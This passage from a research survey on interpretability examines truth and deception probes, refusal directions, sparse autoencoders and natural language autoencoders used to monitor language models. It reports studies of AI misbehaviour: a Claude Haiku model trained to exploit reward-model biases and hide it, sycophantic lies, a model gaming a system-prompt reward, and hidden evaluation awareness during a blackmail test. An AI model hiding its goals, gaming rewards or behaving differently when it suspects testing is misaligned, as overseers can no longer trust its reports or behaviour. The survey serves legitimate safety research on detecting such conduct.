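Ying and colleagues found much better transfer in Llama 3.3 70B. They mostly used ready-made statements, which they sorted into five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The definitional probe, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements.

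Some of this transfer may come from a confound. For four of the five kinds, a language model produced the false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not". A probe could therefore score somewhat higher on all four by treating "not" as a sign of falsehood. The fifth kind, the ethical examples, came from an existing dataset, so transfer between it and the others is better evidence.

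The single-kind probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, while a probe trained on all the datasets did well. The same happened with a dataset in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement goes against that instruction, so Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies in this dataset. They conclude that the model has general truth directions as well as specific ones, and that training on a single dataset fails to isolate the general ones.

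### Shared features and shared readouts

We can test both conclusions with the earlier toy model, now with seven cues. In the first version, a shared feature of strength 1 is active under every cue, and each cue also has its own feature of strength 2. In the second, there is no shared feature, and each cue's own feature has strength 6. As before, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the probes are differences of means. The table gives their AUROCs.

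| Features | One cue, tested on another | Six cues, tested on the seventh | All seven cues, tested on each | Ceiling probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 1, own 2 | 0.624 | 0.708 | 0.812 | 0.943 |
| No shared feature, own 6 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.946 | 1.000 |

In the first row, a probe built from K other cues has weights in the proportions (K, 2, …, 2), with K for the shared feature and 2 for each cue's own. On a new cue, only the shared feature helps, so the separation is

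K/√(K² + 4K) = √(K/(K + 4)).

For six cues this is 0.775, which gives an AUROC of 0.708. No other weighted sum of the six probes does better, so they can't rebuild the seventh direction to anywhere near the 0.943 ceiling, even though all seven cues share a feature. The failed reconstruction by Azizian and colleagues is therefore compatible with a shared truth direction, as long as each task also has strong features of its own.

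The second row counts against the opposite conclusion, that the datasets all share a feature. A probe trained on all seven cues scores 0.946 on each, although no two cues have a feature in common. The probe adds up seven unrelated features. The all-dataset probe therefore shows that one direction can read out every dataset, but the model may still have no feature that they all share. Detecting a shared feature requires a leave-one-dataset-out test.

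The dataset with the dishonest persona gives another reason to doubt that the all-dataset probe detects literal truth. A feature for literal truth would be more active on true statements both with and without the persona, but the labels in the two settings are opposite. A single probe can fit both only by relying on features that behave differently in each setting. A probe trained on the persona dataset alone had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it mostly ranked them in the wrong order.

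Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) provide better evidence for a shared feature in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and tested it on statements about which country a city is in. At layer 25, its AUROC averaged 0.96 across plain, negated and combined statements. Vocabulary can hardly explain this, because the two sets have almost no words in common.

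Probes transferred much worse to statements that require counting, such as a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. The best test used a probe trained on the same kind of statement with two cities, which a model can check without really counting. This probe scored 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for the ceiling probe. The shared feature may be weak when the model has to keep count, or the longer lists may differ in some other way that affects the probe.

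### True statements and correct answers

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. In the study by Azizian and colleagues, a probe trained on all seven tasks, including the target task, did only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. Ying and colleagues define truth directions by what they encode, regardless of whether the model uses them. By that definition, the seven-task probe would be a fairly good general direction too.

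Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the separate probes worked about as well as training on all seven tasks together. They infer that the directions are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping probes would have interfered with one another. But probes that overlap with the same sign reinforce each other. In the toy model, adding up the seven difference-of-means probes gives the same direction as pooling the data, whether or not the cues share a feature.

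The studies also measure different things. Ying and colleagues mostly studied whether statements given to the model were true, while Azizian and colleagues studied whether the model's own answers were correct. A model that miscalculates may have no internal sign of the error. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent. In its experiments, a probe predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did.

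A probe for correct answers may therefore rely on signs of difficulty that vary between tasks, such as an obscure name in trivia or a long calculation in maths. The visible text can also contain such signs. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of a generated answer predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes did. It also finds that rough automatic labels for correctness can create a false signal that persists in transfer tests.

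This can't be the whole explanation, because transfer can also fail when the researcher supplies the answers. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on correct and incorrect answers from question datasets. Probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several combined datasets raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. As in the toy model, that improvement could come from a shared feature or from a sum of separate ones.

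Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove confounds from probes that detect whether a model's own answers are correct. They put the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to detect whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers were equally likely to get either word, so a feature such as answer length couldn't predict the label by itself.

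The design works less well with the nonlinear probes that the paper favours. If correct answers tend to be short, a nonlinear probe can learn that "True" is right after short answers and "False" after long ones. A linear probe can't combine length with the added word, so its results are easier to trust. The linear probes that did best on the source dataset took the covariance of the activations into account and were trained only on TriviaQA. Across three models, they scored 0.63 to 0.70 on a second dataset and 0.56 to 0.66 on a third. The nonlinear probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on the second and 0.57 to 0.68 on the third.

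These results suggest that some of the signal for a correct answer does transfer. But all three datasets consist of factual questions, and Azizian and colleagues found transfer between such datasets too. Repeating the experiment with maths and biology would be a better test of their claim.

### Comparing probes by their scores

The low cosines are weak evidence for separate directions. In the data from Ying and colleagues, most pairs of truth probes had a plain cosine near zero, even pairs that transferred almost perfectly. The weighted cosine mentioned earlier is a better measure of similarity. For probes u and v, it is

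cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √[(uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv)],

where Σ is the covariance of the activations on the target inputs.

The weighted cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores. Its numerator is the covariance of u · h and v · h, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If u is the source-built probe and v is the ceiling probe, it measures how closely the first probe's scores follow the second's. Directions along which the activations hardly vary have little effect on either score, so they have little effect on the correlation. Llama's activations had 8,192 dimensions, but fewer than 100 accounted for most of the variation. Random differences in thousands of nearly unused dimensions can make two probes look unrelated by the unweighted cosine even when their scores agree.

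Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, work out why this correlation predicts AUROC so well. Let s be the source-built probe's separation on the target inputs, divided by the noise in its scores. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), as in the toy model. If the classes are also equally large and the ceiling probe separates them widely, the weighted cosine is close to

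s/√(4 + s²).

Both quantities rise with s and level off at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line, with a slope of 1/√π (about 0.56) at the centre.

| Separation s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.921 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.983 | 0.969 |

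The relation held across three models and 24 datasets covering truth, gender classification and standard language tasks. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in transfer in every setting, while the plain cosine explained between 6% and 72%. Because the same linear relation appears for unrelated concepts, the earlier figure of 98% is weak evidence about truth in particular. It mostly follows from the mathematics of two correlated scores.

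A builder also can't use the weighted cosine to predict transfer without labels, because it requires a ceiling probe. It is more useful for checking whether two probes that look perpendicular detect different things. A weighted comparison of the seven probes from Azizian and colleagues might show that some are more alike than their plain cosines suggest, but it wouldn't change the poor AUROCs for transfer between maths and trivia.

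The nearly disjoint sets of coordinates have a similar weakness. When several coordinates carry the same information, a probe trained with a penalty on the number of weights may keep one and discard the rest, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. Training two sparse probes on different halves of the same task's data would show how much overlap to expect when the underlying direction is the same.

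### Separating general directions from specific ones

Ordinary training mixes general and specific features in one probe. To separate them, Ying and colleagues ran iterative nullspace projection in two stages.

1. Train a probe on all the datasets together, record its direction, delete it and repeat. The recorded directions are the general ones.
2. Start from activations without the general directions. For each dataset, train and delete probes using only that dataset's examples. These directions are the specific ones.

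They also added intermediate rounds for groups of similar datasets, because a direction that works for only three of them would otherwise be grouped with the dataset-specific directions.

The first general direction classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset, and the next few also worked across datasets. The specific directions still did well on their own datasets but were close to chance on most others.

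The specific directions are harder to interpret than the general ones. A direction that separates true from false in only one dataset could be a specialised truth feature or, equally, a quirk of how that dataset was written. Both would survive the first stage and fail to transfer. A second dataset on the same subject by a different author could distinguish them. If a direction found in one author's fictional statements also worked on the other's, a quirk of the writing would be a less likely explanation.

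The team then used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time and retrained probes on the rest. The new probes were still almost perfect on their own kinds, but they transferred well to some datasets and badly to others, and which transfers failed depended on the kind the team had erased. In a simple model of overlapping subspaces fitted to these results, most of the capacity went to subspaces shared by three to six datasets. Truth in this model thus seems to involve partly overlapping groups of directions, with few directions that are completely general or completely specific.

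Steering gave the specific directions some support. Ying and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and compared the log-probability of each correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small. An increase of 0.05 raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The effects were close to zero on questions where the model initially gave the wrong answer a higher probability, so steering along the specific directions mostly increased the model's confidence in correct answers it already rated as more likely.

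The test also favoured the specific directions. Many came from collections of facts, which resemble the test questions, while the general direction also had to fit sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones and that only those specific directions influence the model's answers. If so, the general direction could work well in a monitor and still be useless for steering. A fair comparison would also measure steering on sycophantic answers and other kinds of deception.

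### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues found that post-training, which turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant, changes how well truth probes transfer. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
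| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The weighted cosine between the two kinds of probe also fell. Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the team penalised large weights more heavily. Someone who tests a probe on the base model could therefore overestimate how well it will work on the assistant.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this reorganisation may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. But post-training could increase sycophancy and change a model's truth directions without either causing the other. To test for a link, a researcher could track both during post-training, or reverse the change in the activations and see whether the model became less sycophantic.

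The sycophancy data has a possible confound too. The team asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a user who claims expertise and proposes an answer. In the positive examples, the user proposes a different answer from the model's original one, and the model switches to it. In the negative examples, the user proposes the model's original answer, and the model keeps it. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe could separate them by detecting that the user's suggestion conflicts with the model's original answer. Testing the probe on cases where the user proposes a different answer and the model keeps its original answer would show whether the probe detects the lie or the conflict.

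The format may also partly explain the 0.55 on sycophantic lies. The truth probes were trained on complete statements, while the sycophancy data contains answers such as "(D)", whose truth depends on a question earlier in the prompt. It would be useful to test the probes on honest mistakes in the same multiple-choice format. If they missed those too, their failure would have little to do with sycophancy.

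### Negated statements

A truth probe trained on affirmative statements can rank negated statements in the wrong order. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B onward, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both kinds of statement.

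A simple model explains the reversal. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation is

h = τ t_G + τp t_P + other features,

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose relation to truth depends on polarity. In affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P). In negated statements it is 2(t_G − t_P). If the two directions are perpendicular, a probe w = t_G + t_P built from affirmative statements separates true from false negated ones by

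2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

This is negative whenever t_P is longer than t_G, which reverses the ranking.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%, so the model predicts a reversal. At layer 12 both explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G dominated. An earlier study had analysed only layer 12 and described truth as a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues argue that this subspace belongs to a transitional stage in the model's processing.

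For these statements, the product τp is 1 when the city is in the country named and −1 when it isn't. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" therefore both have a τp of 1, although only the first is true. The early probes may be detecting whether the city and country match, which coincides with truth in any training set of purely affirmative statements. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements makes the t_P terms cancel, just as format cancels in a crossed design.

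Text alone can produce the same kind of reversal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of statements, without activations, and compared them with published truth probes for Llama 2. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the text classifier was right 0% of the time and the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model 7%. That probe had probably learned a relation between the numbers that the new wording reverses. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time, only slightly above chance. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

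Training on more varied statements can help a probe generalize. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together and found that they also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". The best layer to probe still differed between models, and in Gemma 2 9B a logistic-regression probe was less stable than one designed to separate truth from polarity.

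The surrounding prompt also affects probe directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before statements of simple facts, without changing the facts or their labels, the new probe directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones, and the old probes' AUROC fell sharply in some layers. A builder who chooses a layer using plain affirmative statements could therefore end up with a probe that gives reversed results on negated statements or fails when the monitor's prompt includes a question.

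### Refusal

Refusal, like truthfulness, appears to be encoded in several directions. Earlier work had found that a single direction strongly influences whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate difference-of-means directions for 11 categories. These included harmful requests, requests that were too vague, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

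Pairs of directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. The safety categories resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Cosines around 0.5 don't necessarily indicate a shared component, because most of the directions start from the same average of harmless prompts. If three group averages were unrelated random points in a space with thousands of dimensions, they would form a nearly equilateral triangle. The directions from one point to the other two would meet at about 60 degrees, which is a cosine of about 0.5.

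Ablating a direction derived from safety refusals gave more direct evidence. It largely removed refusals of that type, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time in the non-safety categories. They must have relied on something else in those categories, which a refusal probe built only from harmful requests could miss.

Steering the model along almost any of these directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the directions differed mainly in how the model phrased its refusals. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, also found an effect on phrasing in a small study of two categories. But at the strengths that Joad and colleagues report, the models refused nearly everything, so the directions could hardly differ in how often they caused refusals. Different directions could also look alike under steering because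 they trigger the same response in later layers.

Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a possible reason for the similarity. The categories shared a core of refusal features, and each also had more specialised features related to the refusal's subject or style. Steering along any of the directions could activate the shared core, but deleting the safety direction could leave many of the specialised features intact.

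## Finding features without choosing a cue first

A probe can find only a concept that someone has named, and only in the kinds of examples someone has collected. Some other methods start from unlabelled activations, so they might find a feature for lying in role-play even if nobody had thought to collect examples of it. The best known of these methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Joad and colleagues used to find shared and specialised refusal features.

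### A dictionary learned without labels

An SAE rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of strengths, one for each item in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the list,

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where each column of W_dec is the direction of one item. The dictionary usually has many more items than the activation has dimensions. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, it has 8,192 items for 768 dimensions. A common form of the training loss is

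‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the items, which pushes most of them to zero and makes z a sparse code.

The trained items are identified only by number. To name one, a researcher collects the texts that activate it most, and a person or a language model describes what those texts have in common.

The SAE can only learn items for what its training corpus contains, and the name a researcher gives an item depends on which texts they search for top examples.

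*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how an SAE can miss a feature because of the text it was trained on. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. In earlier work, AI agents investigating this model could find the root cause of its behavior with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but not with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a new SAE on generic text. Agents using it cited features in their reports for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself.

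### One neuron with three meanings

The naming step misled researchers before SAEs became popular. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they were about someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone using only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a misleading name.

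Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences, and the table shows how often both annotators found a pattern.

| Sentences shown | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% |

Across four collections, a neuron's top examples showed 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions also showed patterns, which is more worrying because there is no reason to think that a random direction is a feature. A clear pattern in a direction's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction encodes that pattern.

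Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The furthest sentences along any direction therefore often come from the same small area and share a topic, whatever the direction encodes.

Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. The team divided each collection into five levels of a neuron's activation and counted how often each word appeared at each level. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the levels for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. It did so in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but this is still far more than chance, because randomly ordered counts would rise or fall steadily 1.7% of the time in one collection and almost never in all four.

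Makelov and colleagues attribute the conflicting patterns to polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is supposed to reduce this by giving each thing its own feature, but researchers still name the features from the examples that activate them most. Using more varied examples helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of them. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron were most active only in one kind of text.

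*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to describe an item from its decoder direction alone, which avoids the search for examples. The description could still be wrong, so a researcher would have to test it on several kinds of text.

### Feature absorption

As with Goodfire's reward-hacking direction, top examples can't show which relevant inputs an item misses. The training loss can itself create such gaps.

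Suppose a model encodes "begins with E" along a unit vector u and "elephant" along a perpendicular unit vector v. The activation is u + v for "elephant" and u for other words that begin with E. The obvious dictionary has one item for u and one for v. Both have strength 1 on "elephant", so the sparsity penalty for that word is 2λ.

A different dictionary has one item for u and one for (u + v)/√2. On "elephant", the second item alone rebuilds the activation exactly with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. The two dictionaries do equally well on other words that begin with E. Training therefore favours this dictionary, in which the "begins with E" item does not activate on "elephant". The item's encoder can do this with the weights u − v, which give 1 for other E words and 0 for "elephant". Its top examples would all begin with E, so its name would look right.

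*A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this feature absorption. It describes a real case in which a first-letter item didn't activate, while a more specific item carried the information about the letter and affected the model's output. Changing the SAE's settings reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it. No SAE in the study identified first letters as well as a logistic-regression probe did.

An SAE can also split a general feature entirely into narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general.

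Measuring absorption requires labels. In the usual procedure, described in *Tree SAE* (2026), researchers train a linear probe for a letter, pick the SAE items that best predict that letter, and count the words on which those items fail. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a word as fully absorbed only if the chosen items are almost inactive and another item accounts for at least 40% of the activation's projection onto the probe's direction. This works well for spelling, where the right answer is obvious and examples are plentiful, but a reference probe for deception would itself depend on a cue.

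An SAE item that seems to represent deception might therefore not activate during role-play because a more specific item activates instead. In that case, the dictionary contains the missing feature under a different label.

### SAEs against ordinary probes

If SAE items correspond to the model's real concepts, a probe built from them should need less data and transfer better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they kept the items whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, then fitted a logistic regression on them.

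They tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five standard methods. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its performance on the test set. When SAE probes were among the options, they chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not improve average performance when training data was scarce or unbalanced. On eight test sets that differed from the training data, including some in another language and some with cartoon characters in place of historical figures, ordinary logistic regression generally transferred better than SAE probes.

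The way they chose items may explain some of this. Like any difference of means, it ignores whatever is inactive in the source examples.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability, or whether a question can be answered from the information given. They searched 131,000 features of a Gemma 2 sparse autoencoder for ones that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. At layer 31, the best features had an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe on the activations.

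The team then tested the items and the linear probe on four other datasets. Both did well on equations, where an unanswerable problem contains an undefined variable. A few items matched the probe on another set of passage questions. Some items did well on questions about celebrities' ages, which require the model to recognise the name, but the probe did badly. The items did badly on yes-or-no questions. Their performance across the datasets ranged from nearly random to better than the probe's.

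At layer 20, the SQuAD items did worse, especially on celebrities. Heindrich and colleagues did find good layer-20 items for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. Combining several SQuAD items improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single item.

The SAE had thus found useful features without labels, but the team used labelled examples to choose among them, which reintroduced the cue. This makes SAEs more promising for finding missed features than for building a monitor. A researcher could compare the role-play lies that a story-built probe scores low with matched honest role-play. SAE features that differ between the two would be candidates for what the probe missed.

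It also helps to know which features the probe already uses. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) traces a probe's score back through sparse features that replace the model's MLPs. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that contributed only to a toxicity probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time but hardly affected the score. A feature that separates role-play lies from honest role-play but is absent from the probe's trace would be a good candidate for one the probe misses. Tests would still be needed to show whether the feature matters to the model, since these results show that a feature can drive a probe's score without affecting the next word.

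### New combinations of familiar factors

Superposition can make a linear probe fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues pointed out. A small example shows how. Suppose a network stores three concepts in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

We want a probe for concept 1. The positive training examples all contain concepts 1 and 2, so their activation is (0.5, 0.87). The negative examples contain concepts 2 and 3, so theirs is (−1, 0). The difference of means is (1.5, 0.87), which gives the positives a score of 1.5 and the negatives −1.5. A new input with concepts 1 and 3 has activation (0.5, −0.87) and scores 0, halfway between the two groups.

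Sparse coding handles this input correctly if it knows the three directions. It looks for the smallest non-negative strengths that rebuild the activation, and finds 1, 0 and 1. More generally, it solves

minimise ½‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

from scratch for each input, where W is the dictionary. An SAE's encoder has to produce its code in a single step, using weights that it learned from the combinations in its training data.

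In experiments on synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld some combinations of concepts from training and tested on them. Per-sample sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. When it had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored 0.92 against a linear probe's 0.83 with at most 500 concepts, but fell behind the probe with many more. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

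The quality of the dictionary limits how well sparse coding works. In the full paper's experiments, replacing an SAE's encoder with per-sample coding barely helped, because many of the directions in the SAE's dictionary were wrong. This contradicts the claim, made in the abstract in the conference proceedings, that per-sample coding gives large gains even with an SAE's dictionary.

The advantage on real language models is small so far. The table gives the average test accuracy, in per cent, on text-classification tasks.

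| Input to the classifier | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE codes | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Sparse coding with its own learned dictionary | 92.38 | 95.79 |

None of these tasks holds out a combination from training, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark of ordinary text that does. It is still unknown whether sparse coding would detect deception in an unfamiliar combination, such as lying politely in a medical role-play.

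### Turning activations into English

Naming the items in an SAE's code takes a separate step. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, uses English text as the code. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study.

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
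2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to produce the original activation.

The training loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The trained NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

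This loss does not require the descriptions to be readable. Without initial training, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the team first trained both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had given Opus a passage and asked it what a language model would be thinking about at that point. No one had to name a concept in advance, but the summaries probably influenced what the verbalizer mentions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

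### Evaluation awareness that the model doesn't mention

Anthropic used NLAs to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, but an NLA description included the words "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

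Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this more widely by taking 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and having a language model grade the NLA descriptions. A transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. This happened in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified (a coding benchmark), and under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. In the coding tests for destructive actions, the model never mentioned that it might be in a test.

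The absolute percentages mean little, because a single flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, which magnifies rare errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model's own text showed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement didn't mention a test.

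Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements changed as expected in three comparisons.

- Measured awareness was generally higher on evaluations than on real use.
- Steering towards evaluation awareness raised it on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.
- When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the changes were within noise.

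The first and third comparisons change the format along with the context. For example, one rewrite turned a formal chemistry question into a casual message from someone in a lab. The same confound affected evaluation-awareness probes, and Devbunova's real requests in benchmark format would be a useful control.

Steering towards awareness mainly shows that the verbalizer can read the direction the researchers added. Steering away is more informative because it suggests that the original descriptions depended on something along that direction. But steering can also change the model's response, and therefore the text that the NLA describes.

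### When the description is wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the input text. For a passage about Korean history, for example, one description included a historical source that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than those about details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding with another method.

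Reconstruction error isn't a reliable way to detect false claims. Deleting true claims from a description increased the error more than deleting false ones did, but only on average. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. These tests cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's internal reasoning could be less reliable.

The two modules could also develop a private code, in which false wording helps the reconstructor. The team tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that private codes consistently developed in synthetic tests where the right description was known. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee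 that each claim in a description is true. To reduce such errors, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes training on preferences between descriptions instead.

Editing a description allows a causal test. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a rule in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Steering along the difference between the two outputs made the model give odd numbers more often than steering along a random direction did, so the description had captured something that affected the model's choice.

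NLAs also helped in the investigation of the Haiku model that exploited reward-model biases. Without seeing the training data, agents with an NLA found the root cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA's training text didn't include the invented documents, but both its modules started as copies of the model under investigation, so their weights already held some knowledge of those documents. Explanations from an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so the choice of layer can cause a miss here too.

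A researcher could look for what a deception probe built from stories has missed by running an NLA on role-play lies that the probe scores low and on matched honest role-play. Themes that recur only in the NLA's descriptions of the lies would suggest a concept to label and test with an ordinary probe. The NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so this is practical for a few dozen transcripts but not for monitoring all of a model's traffic.

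### Predicting activations from known features

An encoding probe reverses an ordinary probe by predicting the activation from a list of known features. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, fit a linear regression with a penalty on large weights and report the unexplained variance,

UV = (squared error of the prediction) / (total variation in the activations) = 1 − R².

They then remove one group of features, refit the regression and see how much UV rises. The increase measures what that group contributes beyond all the others.

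An encoding probe can give very different results from an ordinary probe. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But the encoding probe showed that speech sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker's identity did. After the model was fine-tuned to identify speakers, its top layers encoded almost nothing but the speaker's identity. An ordinary probe could still detect speech sounds there, although they explained almost none of the variance in the activations.

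The method also helps with confounds, such as a grammar probe that really detects particular words. In BERT, grammatical features still improved the prediction when the regression already included word vectors, so BERT's activations contain grammatical information that those vectors don't capture.

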